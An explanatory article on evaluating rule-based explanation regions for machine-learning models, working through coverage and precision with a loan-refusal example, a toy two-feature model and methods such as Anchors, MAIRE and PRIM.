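# Measuring the quality of rule-based explanation regions: coverage, precision and maximality

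## What an explanation region is

An explanation region is a set of inputs for which a machine-learning model supposedly gives the same answer that it gave in one particular case. A rule describes the region by listing conditions, and every input that meets all of them is in the region. Such regions are used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. Researchers judge them mainly by three measures. Coverage is how many inputs the region contains, precision is how often the model gives the same answer inside it, and maximality is whether the region could have been larger.

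The models being explained are usually black boxes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for models that hide the logic of their internal processes, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles. Someone who wants to explain such a model can still give it inputs and read the outputs, and each such query is a model call. Explanation regions are local explanations, which means they explain a model's decision on a single case. The survey contrasts local methods with global ones, which aim to explain the model's whole logic.

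### A refused loan

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a 22-year-old woman who asks a bank for €4,000 to buy a car. She is a skilled worker who rents her home and has little in savings and a moderate balance in her checking account. A model that sorts applications into low, moderate and high credit risk classifies hers as moderate, and the bank rejects it. Her nine feature values together are the query point, the single input whose prediction needs explaining. The third column shows the rule she gets.

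| Feature | Applicant | Box: all features may change together | One feature at a time | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | female, male | female, male | female, male |
| Savings | little | little, moderate, rich | little, moderate, rich | little, moderate, rich |
| Purpose | car | car, radio/TV, furniture, others | car, radio/TV, furniture, others | car, radio/TV, furniture, others |
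| Age | 22 | 19 to 22 | 19 to 75 | 19 to 75 |
| Job | skilled | skilled, highly skilled | unskilled, skilled, highly skilled | unskilled, skilled, highly skilled |
| Housing | rent | rent | own, free, rent | own, free, rent |
| Checking account | moderate | little, moderate | little, moderate | little, moderate, rich |
| Credit amount (€) | 4,000 | 4,000 to 5,389 | 2,127 to 8,424 | 276 to 18,424 |
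| Duration (months) | 30 | 26 to 33 | 6 to 44 | 6 to 72 |

A region of this shape is a box, also called a hyperbox, hyperrectangle or hyper-cuboid. It has one interval for each numeric feature and one set of allowed values for each categorical feature. The box is the product B = B₁ × B₂ × … × B₉, so it contains every combination of the allowed values. If a rule leaves out a feature, that feature's interval or set includes every possible value. In *MAIRE*, Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020) report a rule for German credit data with only three conditions for a prediction of good credit: the applicant owns a home, is over 38 and at most 54, and wants the loan for more than 20 and at most 25 months.

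The applicant can read "even if" statements from her box. Even if she had moderate savings and a highly skilled job, her application would still be of moderate risk. Even if her checking account ran low, the risk would be no worse than moderate, which Dandl and colleagues call a safety bound in case her circumstances worsen. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) call such statements semi-factuals and contrast them with counterfactuals, which are "if only" statements. For someone refused a $70,000 loan, a counterfactual might be that the bank would have approved $68,000, and a semi-factual might be that it would have refused even $10,000.

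Most semi-factual methods change one feature as far as they can without changing the decision, and report a single point. A box contains many such points and gives the bounds on the other features within which they hold. People may well want those bounds. Aryal and Keane showed 15 participants pairs of explanations, each consisting of an "even if" sentence and the same sentence with a supporting reason added, such as a fair credit score. Participants picked the longer version 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. The study was very small, though, and it tested single sentences, not a nine-row table.

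The table's fourth column gives the range over which each feature can vary without changing the model's output, while the other eight stay at the applicant's own values. The model would still output moderate risk if only her age changed, to anything from 19 to 75, or if the only change was that she owned her home. The box contains only renters aged 19 to 22 because the output must stay the same for every combination of values inside it, and a wider range for one feature can mean a narrower range for another. The word "rent" in her rule therefore does not mean that the bank refused her for renting. If the output is the same everywhere in a box around her, that box cannot extend beyond the single-feature ranges, because it includes the cases where only one feature changes.

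Features that span their full range are safer to interpret. Sex, savings and purpose do here, so if the model's prediction is constant inside the box, changing only those three features cannot alter it. Dandl and colleagues suggest using this to audit models, since a box with no men might indicate that the model classifies people differently by sex. They add in a footnote that a box with both sexes does not mean the model is fair.

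### What counts as the same answer

Whether the answer "stays the same" depends on the target range, the set of outputs that count as the same answer as the query point's. For a model that outputs a class label, the target range can be the label it gives the query point. For a model that outputs a number, someone has to choose an interval. Dandl and colleagues write it as Y′ = [f(x′) − ε_L, f(x′) + ε_H], where f is the model, x′ is the query point, and ε_L and ε_H are the tolerances below and above the prediction. In the bank's case, a predicted probability of default between 30% and 60% might count as moderate risk, so Y′ would be [0.3, 0.6]. For models that predict a quantity, they used the prediction plus or minus one standard deviation of the model's predictions on the training data. This choice is a convention, and a wider tolerance makes any region look better.

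A box is pure if its precision is exactly 1, meaning that the model's output lies in the target range for every input in the box, except possibly a set of inputs with probability zero. Sharma and colleagues report a precision of 0.94 for the three-condition rule from *MAIRE*, so its box is not pure.

The region must also contain the query point, a requirement called locality, because purity alone would allow a pure box anywhere in the input space. A pure box of fifty-year-old homeowners, all of moderate risk, would correctly describe the bank's model but be of no use to a 22-year-old renter. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) combines both requirements, defining a rule-based explanation of a point as a region that contains the point and within which the classification does not vary.

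Both requirements are trivial to meet if the region can be any size. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) notes that a rule matching only the query point is always valid but of little use. If the region must have some width, it may not exist. Mullins gives the example of a classifier with one numeric feature that outputs 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones. Every open interval contains both kinds, so no point has an explanation. Mullins conjectures that classifiers in actual use do not behave like this, apart from edge cases such as points on a decision boundary.

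The definition does not require an explanation region to be a box. Mullins argues that on continuous features a region can take nearly any shape, and that using balls instead of rectangles does not change which models are explainable. The argument for boxes is that people can read them, and Dandl and colleagues reject ellipsoids and many-sided polytopes for that reason. Mullins observes that Anchors and three similar methods all return rules that define rectangles.

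A pure box around the query point marks inputs where the answer holds, but the answer may also hold in many places outside it. The box therefore addresses only part of what an applicant might ask. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe such a region as sufficient but not necessary for the prediction. They propose learning regions that are both, so that the answer is unlikely outside the region. The exact set of inputs with a given answer would meet both conditions, but for a neural network that set is usually too irregular for anyone to interpret.

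### Regions and lists of weights

The more familiar kind of explanation is a list of weights that show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats Anchors as a boundary case because it outputs a rule instead of a number for each feature. Sharma and colleagues object to feature rankings because they hide ranges. For example, a rank does not show that a feature leads to one class between two values and to another class outside them.

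Ribeiro and colleagues object instead that readers can't tell where a list of weights applies. Their example is a model that predicts the sentiment of sentences. LIME, their earlier method, fits a linear model to the black box's predictions near one case and reports the coefficients. For "This movie is not bad", it gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will be wrong. A rule that requires both "not" and "bad" plainly does not cover that sentence.

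They tested the point on 26people who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Participants had to predict a model's output on new cases, but only when they were very confident. On income data, after one explanation, people with a rule answered 43.1% of the cases and got all of them right, while people with LIME weights answered 89.2% and got 68.3% of them right. On reoffending data, one explanation of either sort led to about 98% correct, and the LIME users answered more cases. After a second explanation, the LIME users were slightly more accurate on income (89.9% against 87.4%) and much less accurate on reoffending (72.9% against 95.8%). The individual figures are uncertain with so few participants, but people with rules do seem to have known better when to abstain, which fits the argument about unclear coverage.

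### Four methods

Four methods for finding boxes come up repeatedly. Anchors, from Ribeiro and colleagues, searches for a short rule, called an anchor, whose precision exceeds a chosen threshold with high probability. MAIRE, from Sharma and colleagues, adjusts the ends of the intervals directly to make the box large while keeping its precision above a threshold. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (Eckstein, Hammer and colleagues, 2002) posed the problem behind MaxBox, which is to find the box that holds the most positive points and no negative ones. PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, looks for boxes where the average outcome is high. Duong's documentation for an R package, *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, credits the method to Friedman and Fisher in 1999.

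MaxBox and PRIM began as tools for exploring data, and their regions did not have to contain a query point. Dandl and colleagues added locality to both so that they could serve as explanation methods. Anchors is still a common point of comparison in 2026. *ReasonX* (2026) and *MiSS* (2026) both report precision and coverage against it. ReasonX derives rules from a decision tree that stands in for the model. MiSS explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, and its developers also tried it on tabular data.

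### The model everywhere, or the inputs that occur

Coverage and precision are probabilities, so they need a probability distribution over inputs, called the reference distribution. It may be the distribution of the data, roughly the people who apply to the bank, or a uniform one in which every combination of feature values counts equally. The choice affects what a region's scores mean. For example, the refused applicant's box contains a highly skilled 19-year-old renter with rich savings and little in the checking account, who wants €5,300 for a television. Such a person may never apply to the bank, and whether the explanation should be correct for them depends on its purpose.

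*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for Shapley values, which are weights that divide a prediction among the features. One version breaks the correlations between features, so it evaluates the model on combinations that may be impossible. The other keeps the correlations, so it can credit a feature the model does not use. In one of the paper's tests, body mass index received some of the credit for a mortality prediction even though it was not an input to the model.

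For a refused borrower, Chen and colleagues favour being true to the model. They trained a model of loan default on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the features to their average values one by one in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they used the ranking from the version that breaks the links between features. For biology, they favour being true to the data. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found that the version with correlations recovered more of the 40. They conclude that being true to the model suits most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) treats that conclusion as an implicit value judgement, a preference for the model over the data it describes.

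Work on regions is split in the same way. Dandl and colleagues want their boxes to be faithful to the model and not to the process that generated the data, so they allow uniform sampling of artificial inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage and precision under a distribution of altered inputs, which they build from a validation dataset when the data are tabular. In an earlier paper, *Even if Explanations* (2023), Aryal and Keane say that the altered case in a semi-factual should stay among plausible inputs. Neither aim alone is quite enough for the refused applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model would do, but only for applications that somebody could file.

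### The running example

The measures are easy to compute by hand for a smaller model. This model has two numeric features, x₁ and x₂, which could be scores for income and savings. Each lies between 0 and 10, so the inputs fill a square. The model outputs "approve" when x₁ is above 6 and x₂ is above 4, and "refuse" otherwise. The query point is (2, 2), a refusal, and the target range is the single label "refuse".

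Two boxes around the query point will recur:

- Box A: x₁ from 0 to 6, x₂ free.
- Box B: x₁ free, x₂ from 0 to 4.

Both contain (2, 2), so both satisfy locality. Both are also pure. Approval requires x₁ above 6, and no point in box A has that, whatever its x₂. Approval also requires x₂ above 4, and no point in box B has that, whatever its x₁. The edges cause no trouble, because at x₁ = 6 or x₂ = 4 exactly the model still refuses. Four points show how the boxes sit:

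| Input (x₁, x₂) | Model output | In box A | In box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | refuse | yes | yes |
| (2, 9) | refuse | yes | no |
| (8, 2) | refuse | no | yes |
| (8, 9) | approve | no | no |

The inputs that the model refuses form an L. Boxes A and B together cover exactly that L, which no single box can do. An applicant who receives box A learns that savings make no difference as long as income stays at 6 or below, while one who receives box B learns that income makes no difference as long as savings stay at 4 or below. Both statements are true and explain the same refusal. Each box leaves out some inputs that the model also refuses, such as (8, 2) for box A.

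The same problem arises here as in the credit table. Starting from (2, 2), either feature can vary from 0 to 10 without changing the answer while the other stays fixed. But combining the two ranges gives the whole square, which is not pure because it contains (8, 9).

Suppose none of the bank's real applicants has both x₁ above 6 and x₂ above 4. With those applicants as the reference distribution, the whole square has precision 1, because the rule "always refuse" is correct for every applicant. Under a uniform distribution, the square's precision is below 1, because the same rule is wrong for every point in the approval corner. Boxes A and B are pure under both distributions.

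## Coverage, or how much a region applies to

Coverage is the probability that an input drawn from the reference distribution falls in the region. For a box B, cov(B) = P(x ∈ B). Coverage does not depend on the model's output, so a box can have high coverage and still be wrong about most of the inputs it contains. Coverage is most useful for choosing between regions that are about equally precise, like boxes A and B in the running example, which are both pure.

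Under a uniform distribution, a box's coverage in the example is its share of the square's area. Box A spans 6 of the 10 units of x₁ and all of x₂, so its coverage is 0.60. Box B spans all of x₁ and 4 of the 10 units of x₂, so its coverage is 0.40. Now suppose 70% of the bank's applicants have x₂ below 4, and x₁ is still uniform for every value of x₂. Box B's coverage rises to 0.70, while Box A's stays at 0.60 because it sets no condition on x₂. Box B now has the higher coverage, although the model and the boxes are the same.

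### Where the reference distribution comes from

Dandl and colleagues define coverage as a probability and estimate it as (1/n) Σ 1(xᵢ ∈ B), the share of n data points that lie in the box. Sharma and colleagues define coverage as the share itself, computed over the training examples. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) uses test examples instead. Any such share differs somewhat from the underlying probability because the sample is finite.

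For Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage as cov(A) = E[A(z)], where z is drawn from their distribution of altered inputs and A(z) is 1 if z meets every condition of the rule and 0 otherwise. For tabular data, coverage is therefore roughly the share of validation rows that satisfy the rule. For a sentence or an image, the altered inputs are all variants of the one case, so coverage describes only that case's surroundings. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that their image alterations do not allow comparisons of explanations across images.

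Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, measure coverage by volume, which needs no data distribution. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, Π(u_d − l_d), where l_d and u_d are the lower and upper ends of the interval for feature d. Their boxes mark where a simple stand-in model agrees with the black-box model, but the formula works for any box. They argue that shifting or rescaling the features doesn't change how boxes rank by volume. If the bank switched from euros to cents, for example, every volume would grow by the same factor.

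This holds only for linear rescaling. If the bank replaced x₂ with each applicant's percentile, in the population where 70% have x₂ below 4, box A would have an area of 6 × 100 = 600 and box B an area of 10 × 70 = 700, so the order would reverse.

Volume also depends on the limits of the feature ranges. Havasi and colleagues require a minimum and maximum for each feature, which they take from the data, because otherwise a feature the model ignores could give a box infinite volume. One applicant with an income score of 20 would double the range of x₁. Box A's volume would stay at 60, while box B's would rise from 40 to 80. Ranking boxes by volume is the same as ranking them by coverage under a uniform distribution, but someone still has to choose the scales and limits that define that distribution.

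### Regions with zero or infinite coverage

Mullins treats coverage as a measure in the mathematical sense, a function that gives each set a size such that the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up. If the distribution of inputs is known, its probabilities serve as the measure. Otherwise, one usually counts points when the features are discrete, uses length, area or volume when they are continuous, and combines the two when they are mixed.

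A region can contain many points and still have size zero. The rule "x₁ is exactly 2" describes a vertical line through the square, and a line has no area. This matters for Anchors because its search either fixes a feature at the query point's value or leaves it free, so numeric features need to be cut into bins beforehand. Dandl and colleagues used 20 quantile bins when they tested Anchors, so a single condition on a numeric feature covers only about 5% of the data used to compute the bins.

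A region can also have a large volume but contain no realistic inputs. Suppose again that no real applicant has both x₁ above 6 and x₂ above 4. A box over that corner would correctly explain why the model approves (8, 9), and it fills 24% of the square, but it covers none of the bank's applicants. Mullins notes that such a rule may be irrelevant to the data. If no test example satisfies a rule, *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* leaves the rule's confidence, the counterpart of precision, undefined. Including the query point in a sample of n points can hide the lack of real applicants, because coverage then cannot fall below 1/n. With 1,000 data points, a tiny box and a huge, almost empty one could both have a coverage of 0.001.

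When a feature has no maximum or minimum and nobody knows the distribution, every rule that leaves that feature free has infinite coverage as measured by volume, so volume cannot be used to rank these rules. Mullins addresses this by requiring a limit on every unbounded feature, which makes the rules longer.

Mullins leaves open how to guarantee a minimum coverage. In his framework, a model is explainable if nearly every input has some explanation, which may be arbitrarily small. His proof relies on shrinking rules as far as necessary, which a minimum coverage would rule out.

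### The effect of many features

The share of the feature space that a box fills shrinks quickly as features are added. A box that keeps 80% of every feature's range fills 0.8ᵈ of a space with d features, which is 64% for two features, 11% for ten and about 1.2% for twenty. A reader who looked at the twenty intervals one by one would probably think the rule covers much more of the space than it does.

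The box for the refused car-loan applicant covers about 0.006% of the input space, even though it has only nine features and three of them span their full range. This figure is the product of the shares of each feature's range that the box keeps, treating numeric features as continuous and giving every category equal weight. Most of the reduction comes from age, credit amount and duration. The share of real applicants in the box could be far higher or lower, because applicants are not spread evenly over the space.

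Differences in volume between boxes grow in the same way. Havasi and colleagues compared their method with a greedy one that starts from a small box and pushes its sides outward. On a cancer dataset with 30 standardised features, with linear models as the stand-ins, the average base-10 logarithm of the volume was 20.9 for their method and 6.2 for the greedy one. A typical box from their method was therefore around 500 trillion times larger. Spread over 30 features, this means sides of about 5 standard deviations instead of 1.6, a real but much less startling improvement.

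They also measured data coverage directly, on artificial data with five clusters of 100 points. Their boxes held on average 82% of the query point's cluster with two features and 53% with ten, while the greedy boxes held 67% and 14%. A box can therefore fill very little of the space and still apply to many of the inputs near the query point.

### Recall, rule length and sets of rules

Coverage is easy to confuse with recall, which is the share of all same-answer inputs that the region contains, P(x ∈ B | f(x) ∈ Y′). Recall equals coverage × precision / P(f(x) ∈ Y′). In the running example, the model refuses 76% of a uniform population and 88% of the population with low savings. Boxes A and B are pure, so their recall in each population is their coverage divided by that population's refusal rate.

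| Reference distribution | Score | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Coverage | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Uniform | Recall | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 70% have x₂ below 4 | Coverage | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 70% have x₂ below 4 | Recall | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Some papers use "coverage" for something closer to recall. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) divides the number of images an explanation applies to by the number that show the behaviour of interest, rather than by the number of all images. In their user study, Ribeiro and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of cases that participants were willing to answer, which depends on the participant as well as the rule.

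Rule length is a rough guide to coverage. Adding a condition to a rule cannot raise its coverage, and the Anchors search relies on this to discard candidates early. But this guarantee applies only between a rule and its own extensions. Boxes A and B, for example, have one condition each but different coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues say only that short anchors are likely to cover more. *ReasonX* compared its own rules with anchors over 100 test cases and found that the anchors were shorter on average but covered less.

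The joint coverage of several rules is the coverage of their union. The separate coverages of boxes A and B add up to 1.00 under a uniform distribution, but the boxes overlap on 0.24 of the square, so together they cover 0.76. Joint coverage matters for understanding the whole model, since a single rule often applies to very few cases. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test data, depending on the dataset and model. For one model of reoffending, the average was 4.8%, but ten well-chosen anchors covered about 50%, roughly what ten average anchors would cover with no overlap. The selection is greedy, at each step adding the anchor that covers the most validation cases missed by the earlier ones.

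For a set of rules meant to describe a whole model, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) take coverage to be the extent to which the set applies at all. In *CFIRE*, they let one version of Anchors add rules until its joint coverage stopped rising, and that version sometimes needed three times as many rules as their own method.

Joint coverage also counts inputs for which different rules make conflicting predictions. Pure boxes with different predictions cannot overlap, but an anchor's prediction may be wrong for a few of the inputs it covers, so two anchors with different predictions can overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their set-up on three datasets with four types of model and found conflicts in every combination.

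### Coverage among connected points

A box is a single solid piece, so a pure box cannot extend across a zone with different answers to reach more inputs with the same answer. Suppose the bank's model also refused everyone with both scores above 9, a small square inside the approval corner. No pure box around a refused applicant at (9.5, 9.5) can be larger than that square. Under a uniform distribution, the best possible box therefore has a coverage of 0.01 and a recall of about 0.013, which look like terrible scores.

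Dandl and colleagues therefore also report a score that counts only points connected to the query point. A point is connected if its output is in the target range and some path leads from it to the query point through points whose outputs are all in the target range. They call the set of connected points the level set, L, and the score is the share of L that lies in the box. The small square scores 1. In the original model, every refused input is connected to (2, 2), so boxes A and B score 0.79 and 0.53, the same as their recall.

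Earlier work on counterfactuals also connects points in this way. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) examined whether a counterfactual reflects what the model learned from data or an accident of its training. They call a counterfactual justified if a path of same-class predictions links it to a correctly classified training example. Nobody can check every point on a path through a black box, so they approximate the path with a chain of sampled points, each within a distance ε of the next, and find these chains with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. A chain can jump across a gap between two separate regions if ε is too large, and the method misses small pockets if there are too few samples.

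Dandl and colleagues use a different search that doesn't require choosing ε, adapted from Kuratomi and colleagues. It starts at the query point and changes its features step by step until they match those of the other point. It changes unordered categorical features first, then ordered ones, and finally all the continuous features together, along a straight line. The search queries the model at evenly spaced points on this line. Because the order of the categorical changes affects which inputs lie on the path, the search tries every order, or 100 random ones if there are more than 100.

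A straight-line check can miss a connection between two inputs. For example, a path through (2, 2) connects a query point at (2, 9) to another refused input at (8, 2), but the straight line between them crosses the approval corner just after x₁ passes 6. Dandl and colleagues accept such misses because a box is convex, which means that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. If the line leaves the target range, no pure box can contain both ends, so the score leaves out only inputs that no pure box around the query point could cover. In practice, checks spaced too far apart can also miss the approval corner. If the search divides this line into six equal steps, every check lands on a refusal and the search wrongly accepts the line.

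### Rare answers and nearby boundaries

Coverage can be low because the answer being explained is rare, not because the method is at fault. The product of coverage and precision is the probability that an input is in the box and gets the same answer, so it cannot exceed the probability of that answer. If a model refuses 2% of applicants, no pure box around a refusal can cover more than 2% of them, and allowing a precision of 0.95 raises the limit only to 2.1%. Recall distinguishes a poor box from a rare answer, because a pure box that held every refusal would have a coverage of 0.02 but a recall of 1.

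Ribeiro and colleagues warn that rare classes and query points near a decision boundary may need very specific anchors. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a married blue-collar worker earns more than $50,000 a year, with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his details flips the prediction, so the anchor fixes nine of his twelve features. Readers learn little from this anchor except that the case is close to a boundary, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a list of weights may be more useful there.

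However, a point near a boundary does not always have a small region. In the running example, (5.9, 3.9) lies beside the approval corner, but boxes A and B both contain it because they extend away from the corner. The region can be small when the boundary cuts across several features at once. If the bank instead refused everyone whose two scores add up to 10 or less, the largest pure box around (2, 2) would cover 25% of the square. The largest around (9, 1), which is on the boundary, would cover 9%, since any increase in either score changes the answer.

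### Coverage for text

A rule for text usually lists words that must be present, so the region has no sides to measure. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) defines the rule's coverage as the share of documents in a corpus that contain all the listed words. In the paper's example, a model classifies a restaurant review as positive, and the anchor contains the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97 and its coverage is 0.12, so 12% of the reviews in the corpus contain all four words.

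Coverage can take a lot of computation to measure, and often no corpus is available when someone wants an explanation. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the standard Anchors code for text therefore looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. The code estimates precision using altered copies of the document. Lopardo and colleagues prove that making these copies is equivalent to flipping a coin for each word outside the anchor and replacing the word with a placeholder if the coin lands heads.

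If coverage were a probability under those same coin flips, with no words held fixed, it would depend only on the number of words in the rule. Each word is kept with probability 1/2, so any four-word rule would have a coverage of 1/16, or about 0.06, whether its words were common or rare. Coverage measured on a corpus also depends on how often the words occur. If both rules were precise enough, a search for the shortest rule would choose one rare dish name over two everyday words, even though the dish might appear in only a handful of reviews.

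## Precision, or how often the model agrees inside the region

Precision is the probability that the model's output is in the target range, given that the input is in the region. For a box B and target range Y′, prec(B) = P(f(x) ∈ Y′ | x ∈ B). This equals the probability that an input is in the box and has an output in the target range, divided by the box's coverage. Precision is therefore undefined for a region with zero coverage, and *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the Anchors search by reusing rules, defines it only for rules with positive coverage.

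Boxes A and B both have precision 1. Box C, which spans x₁ from 0 to 8 and leaves x₂ free, also contains (2, 2) but has lower precision because it extends into the approval corner. A quarter of its width lies above x₁ = 6, and under a uniform distribution 60% of the inputs there have x₂ above 4. The model therefore approves 0.25 × 0.60 = 15% of the inputs in the box, so its precision is 0.85. In the population where 70% of applicants have x₂ below 4, the model approves only 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, and the precision is 0.925.

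| Region | Coverage (uniform) | Precision (uniform) | Coverage (70% have x₂ below 4) | Precision (70% have x₂ below 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Box C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.925 |
| Box A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Box B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

### Accuracy, fidelity and purity

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, defines a rule's precision as its expected accuracy on inputs that meet its conditions. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. Müller and colleagues likewise stress that their rules explain the class the model predicts, not the true class, which is unknown.

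A rule can have high precision even when the model it explains is often wrong. For a logistic regression that predicts reoffending, Ribeiro and colleagues report an average anchor precision of 95.8%. When Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva rebuilt that model for *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, it classified only 60% of test cases correctly.

Precision also differs from the fidelity of a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box. Fidelity is how often the two models agree over all inputs, or all inputs in some neighbourhood, whereas precision counts only the inputs to which the rule applies. LIME's linear models are local surrogates, and Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applied each of them to every test case. This user matched the model on 65.7% to 81.0% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. A simulated user with anchors answered only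 the cases that the anchors covered, and matched the model on 93.4% to 99.7% of them. Each leaf of a surrogate tree is a box, but Dandl and colleagues point out that only deep, overfitted trees have pure leaves.

Purity depends less on the reference distribution than any other level of precision does. If two distributions both have positive density everywhere on the square, a box that is pure under one is pure under the other. This does not apply to the bank with no applicants in the approval corner, because its density there is zero. A precision below 1 can differ between two such distributions. For example, box C's precision would be close to 0 if nearly all applicants had x₁ between 6 and 8 and x₂ above 4.

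Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) conclude in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that an explanation system may need to be reassessed in each new setting. In their example, explanations for an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

### Average precision, sufficiency and consistency

Dasgupta and colleagues score whole explanation systems, which give every input both a prediction and an explanation. One of their measures, sufficiency at an input x, is the probability that a random input to which x's explanation applies gets the same prediction as x. For a box, this equals its precision. Global sufficiency averages this probability over inputs x drawn from the reference distribution, so for boxes it is the average precision of the boxes.

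Their other measure, consistency, compares only inputs that receive the same explanation. Suppose a model labels landscape photographs by habitat and explains the label "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency requires every photograph that gets this explanation to have the same label. Sufficiency extends the requirement to every photograph that contains a zebra, including one that the model explains with "contains a baobab tree".

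Global sufficiency and consistency differ in the running example. Suppose the bank gives box C to every refused applicant with x₁ up to 8, box B to all other refused applicants, and a box over the approval corner to everyone it approves. Under a uniform distribution, these groups make up 68%, 8% and 24% of applicants, and their boxes have precisions of 0.85, 1 and 1. Global sufficiency is therefore 0.68 × 0.85 + 0.08 + 0.24, or about 0.90. Consistency is 1, because no approved applicant receives box C.

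Consistency measures how well someone could recover the prediction from the explanation alone. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, is perfectly consistent, because its weights add up to the prediction minus a constant. A reader can recover the prediction by addition without learning how the model treats anyone else. Sufficiency is the relevant measure for a reader who wants to apply a rule to new cases.

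Average precision can be lower than a surrogate's fidelity even when both are computed on the same boxes. Suppose the black box refuses 90% of the inputs in one leaf of a surrogate tree and approves the other 10%. The tree predicts "refuse" for the whole leaf, so its fidelity there is 0.90. The leaf is the explanation for every input in it, so its precision is 0.90 for the refused inputs and 0.10 for the approved ones. The average precision is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

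The average precisions that Ribeiro and colleagues report in effect estimate global sufficiency. They set the precision threshold at 95%, and seven of their nine averages on test data exceeded it. The other two, both for models that predict reoffending, were 94.8% and 93.4%.

### Scoring against the base rate

The whole square corresponds to a rule with no conditions, so its precision is the share of inputs that the model refuses, which is 0.76 under a uniform distribution. This share, P(f(x) ∈ Y′), is the base rate. A rule's precision is hard to interpret without the base rate, because a rule with no conditions already achieves it.

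One remedy is to compute the fraction of the remaining error that a rule removes: (precision − base rate) / (1 − base rate). Under a uniform distribution, predicting a refusal for everyone is wrong 24% of the time, while predicting it only inside box C is wrong 15% of the time there. The score is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375. In the population with low savings, it is 0.045 / 0.12, also 0.375. Box C's precision rose from 0.85 to 0.925 only because refusals became more common.

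A rule's precision can also be lower than the base rate. In the population with low savings, a box with x₁ from 2 to 10 and x₂ free has a precision of 0.85, the same as box C's under a uniform distribution. But the base rate in that population is 0.88, so inputs inside this box are less likely than average to be refused.

The problem is worst when one answer dominates. If a model refuses 98% of applicants, the rule with no conditions already meets a precision threshold of 0.95. Its coverage is 1, the maximum, so by the definition of the Anchors search it is the best possible anchor for a refusal, even though the applicant learns nothing from it. An approved applicant needs a rule that raises precision from 0.02 to 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models on balanced versions of the datasets, which should put the base rate near one half. A precision of 0.95 then removes about 90%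 of the error that the rule with no conditions would make, so their scores are more impressive than the same scores would be on imbalanced data.

In their tests, Müller and colleagues count a method as successful on a model only if its rules have above-chance precision and every class has at least one rule. This excludes a method that explains only the common class, but the precision requirement is easy to meet. If chance means the base rate, box C meets it in both populations.

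### Precision for numeric outputs

When the model outputs a number, widening the target range can raise a box's precision but never lower it. Suppose the predicted default probabilities in a box are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.65. With a target range of 0.30 to 0.60, the precision is 0.75. Widening the range to 0.25 to 0.65 raises the precision to 1, although the model and the box are unchanged.

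Widening the range also raises the base rate, by different amounts for different query points. Dandl and colleagues used a tolerance of one standard deviation. If the model's predictions follow a normal distribution, a query point with an average prediction then has a base rate of 68%, so a rule with no conditions is right about two-thirds of the time. For a query point two standard deviations above the average, the base rate is only 16%. The same tolerance therefore makes ordinary cases easier to explain than unusual ones, and an average of precisions over many query points mixes the two.

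Precision also doesn't measure how far an output falls outside the target range. With a range of 0.30 to 0.60, a predicted default probability of 0.61 lowers the box's precision as much as one of 0.99. Low precision may therefore come from many outputs just outside the range. Widening the range slightly and scoring the box again would show whether it does.

### Is 0.95 nearly as good as 1?

Box C's precision of 0.85 describes the box as a whole, not its reliability for each person in it. The model always gives the same input the same answer, so the box's prediction for a particular applicant is either right or wrong. It is wrong for everyone in the box with x₁ between 6 and 8 and x₂ above 4, and right for everyone else in the box.

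This matters for an applicant at (7, 2). Box C contains her and leaves x₂, her savings score, free, which suggests that her savings make no difference. But the bank would approve her if that score rose above 4. Box B, which is pure, shows this limit. Dandl and colleagues require a precision of 1 so that when a box spans a feature's full range, readers can rely on that feature having no local effect.

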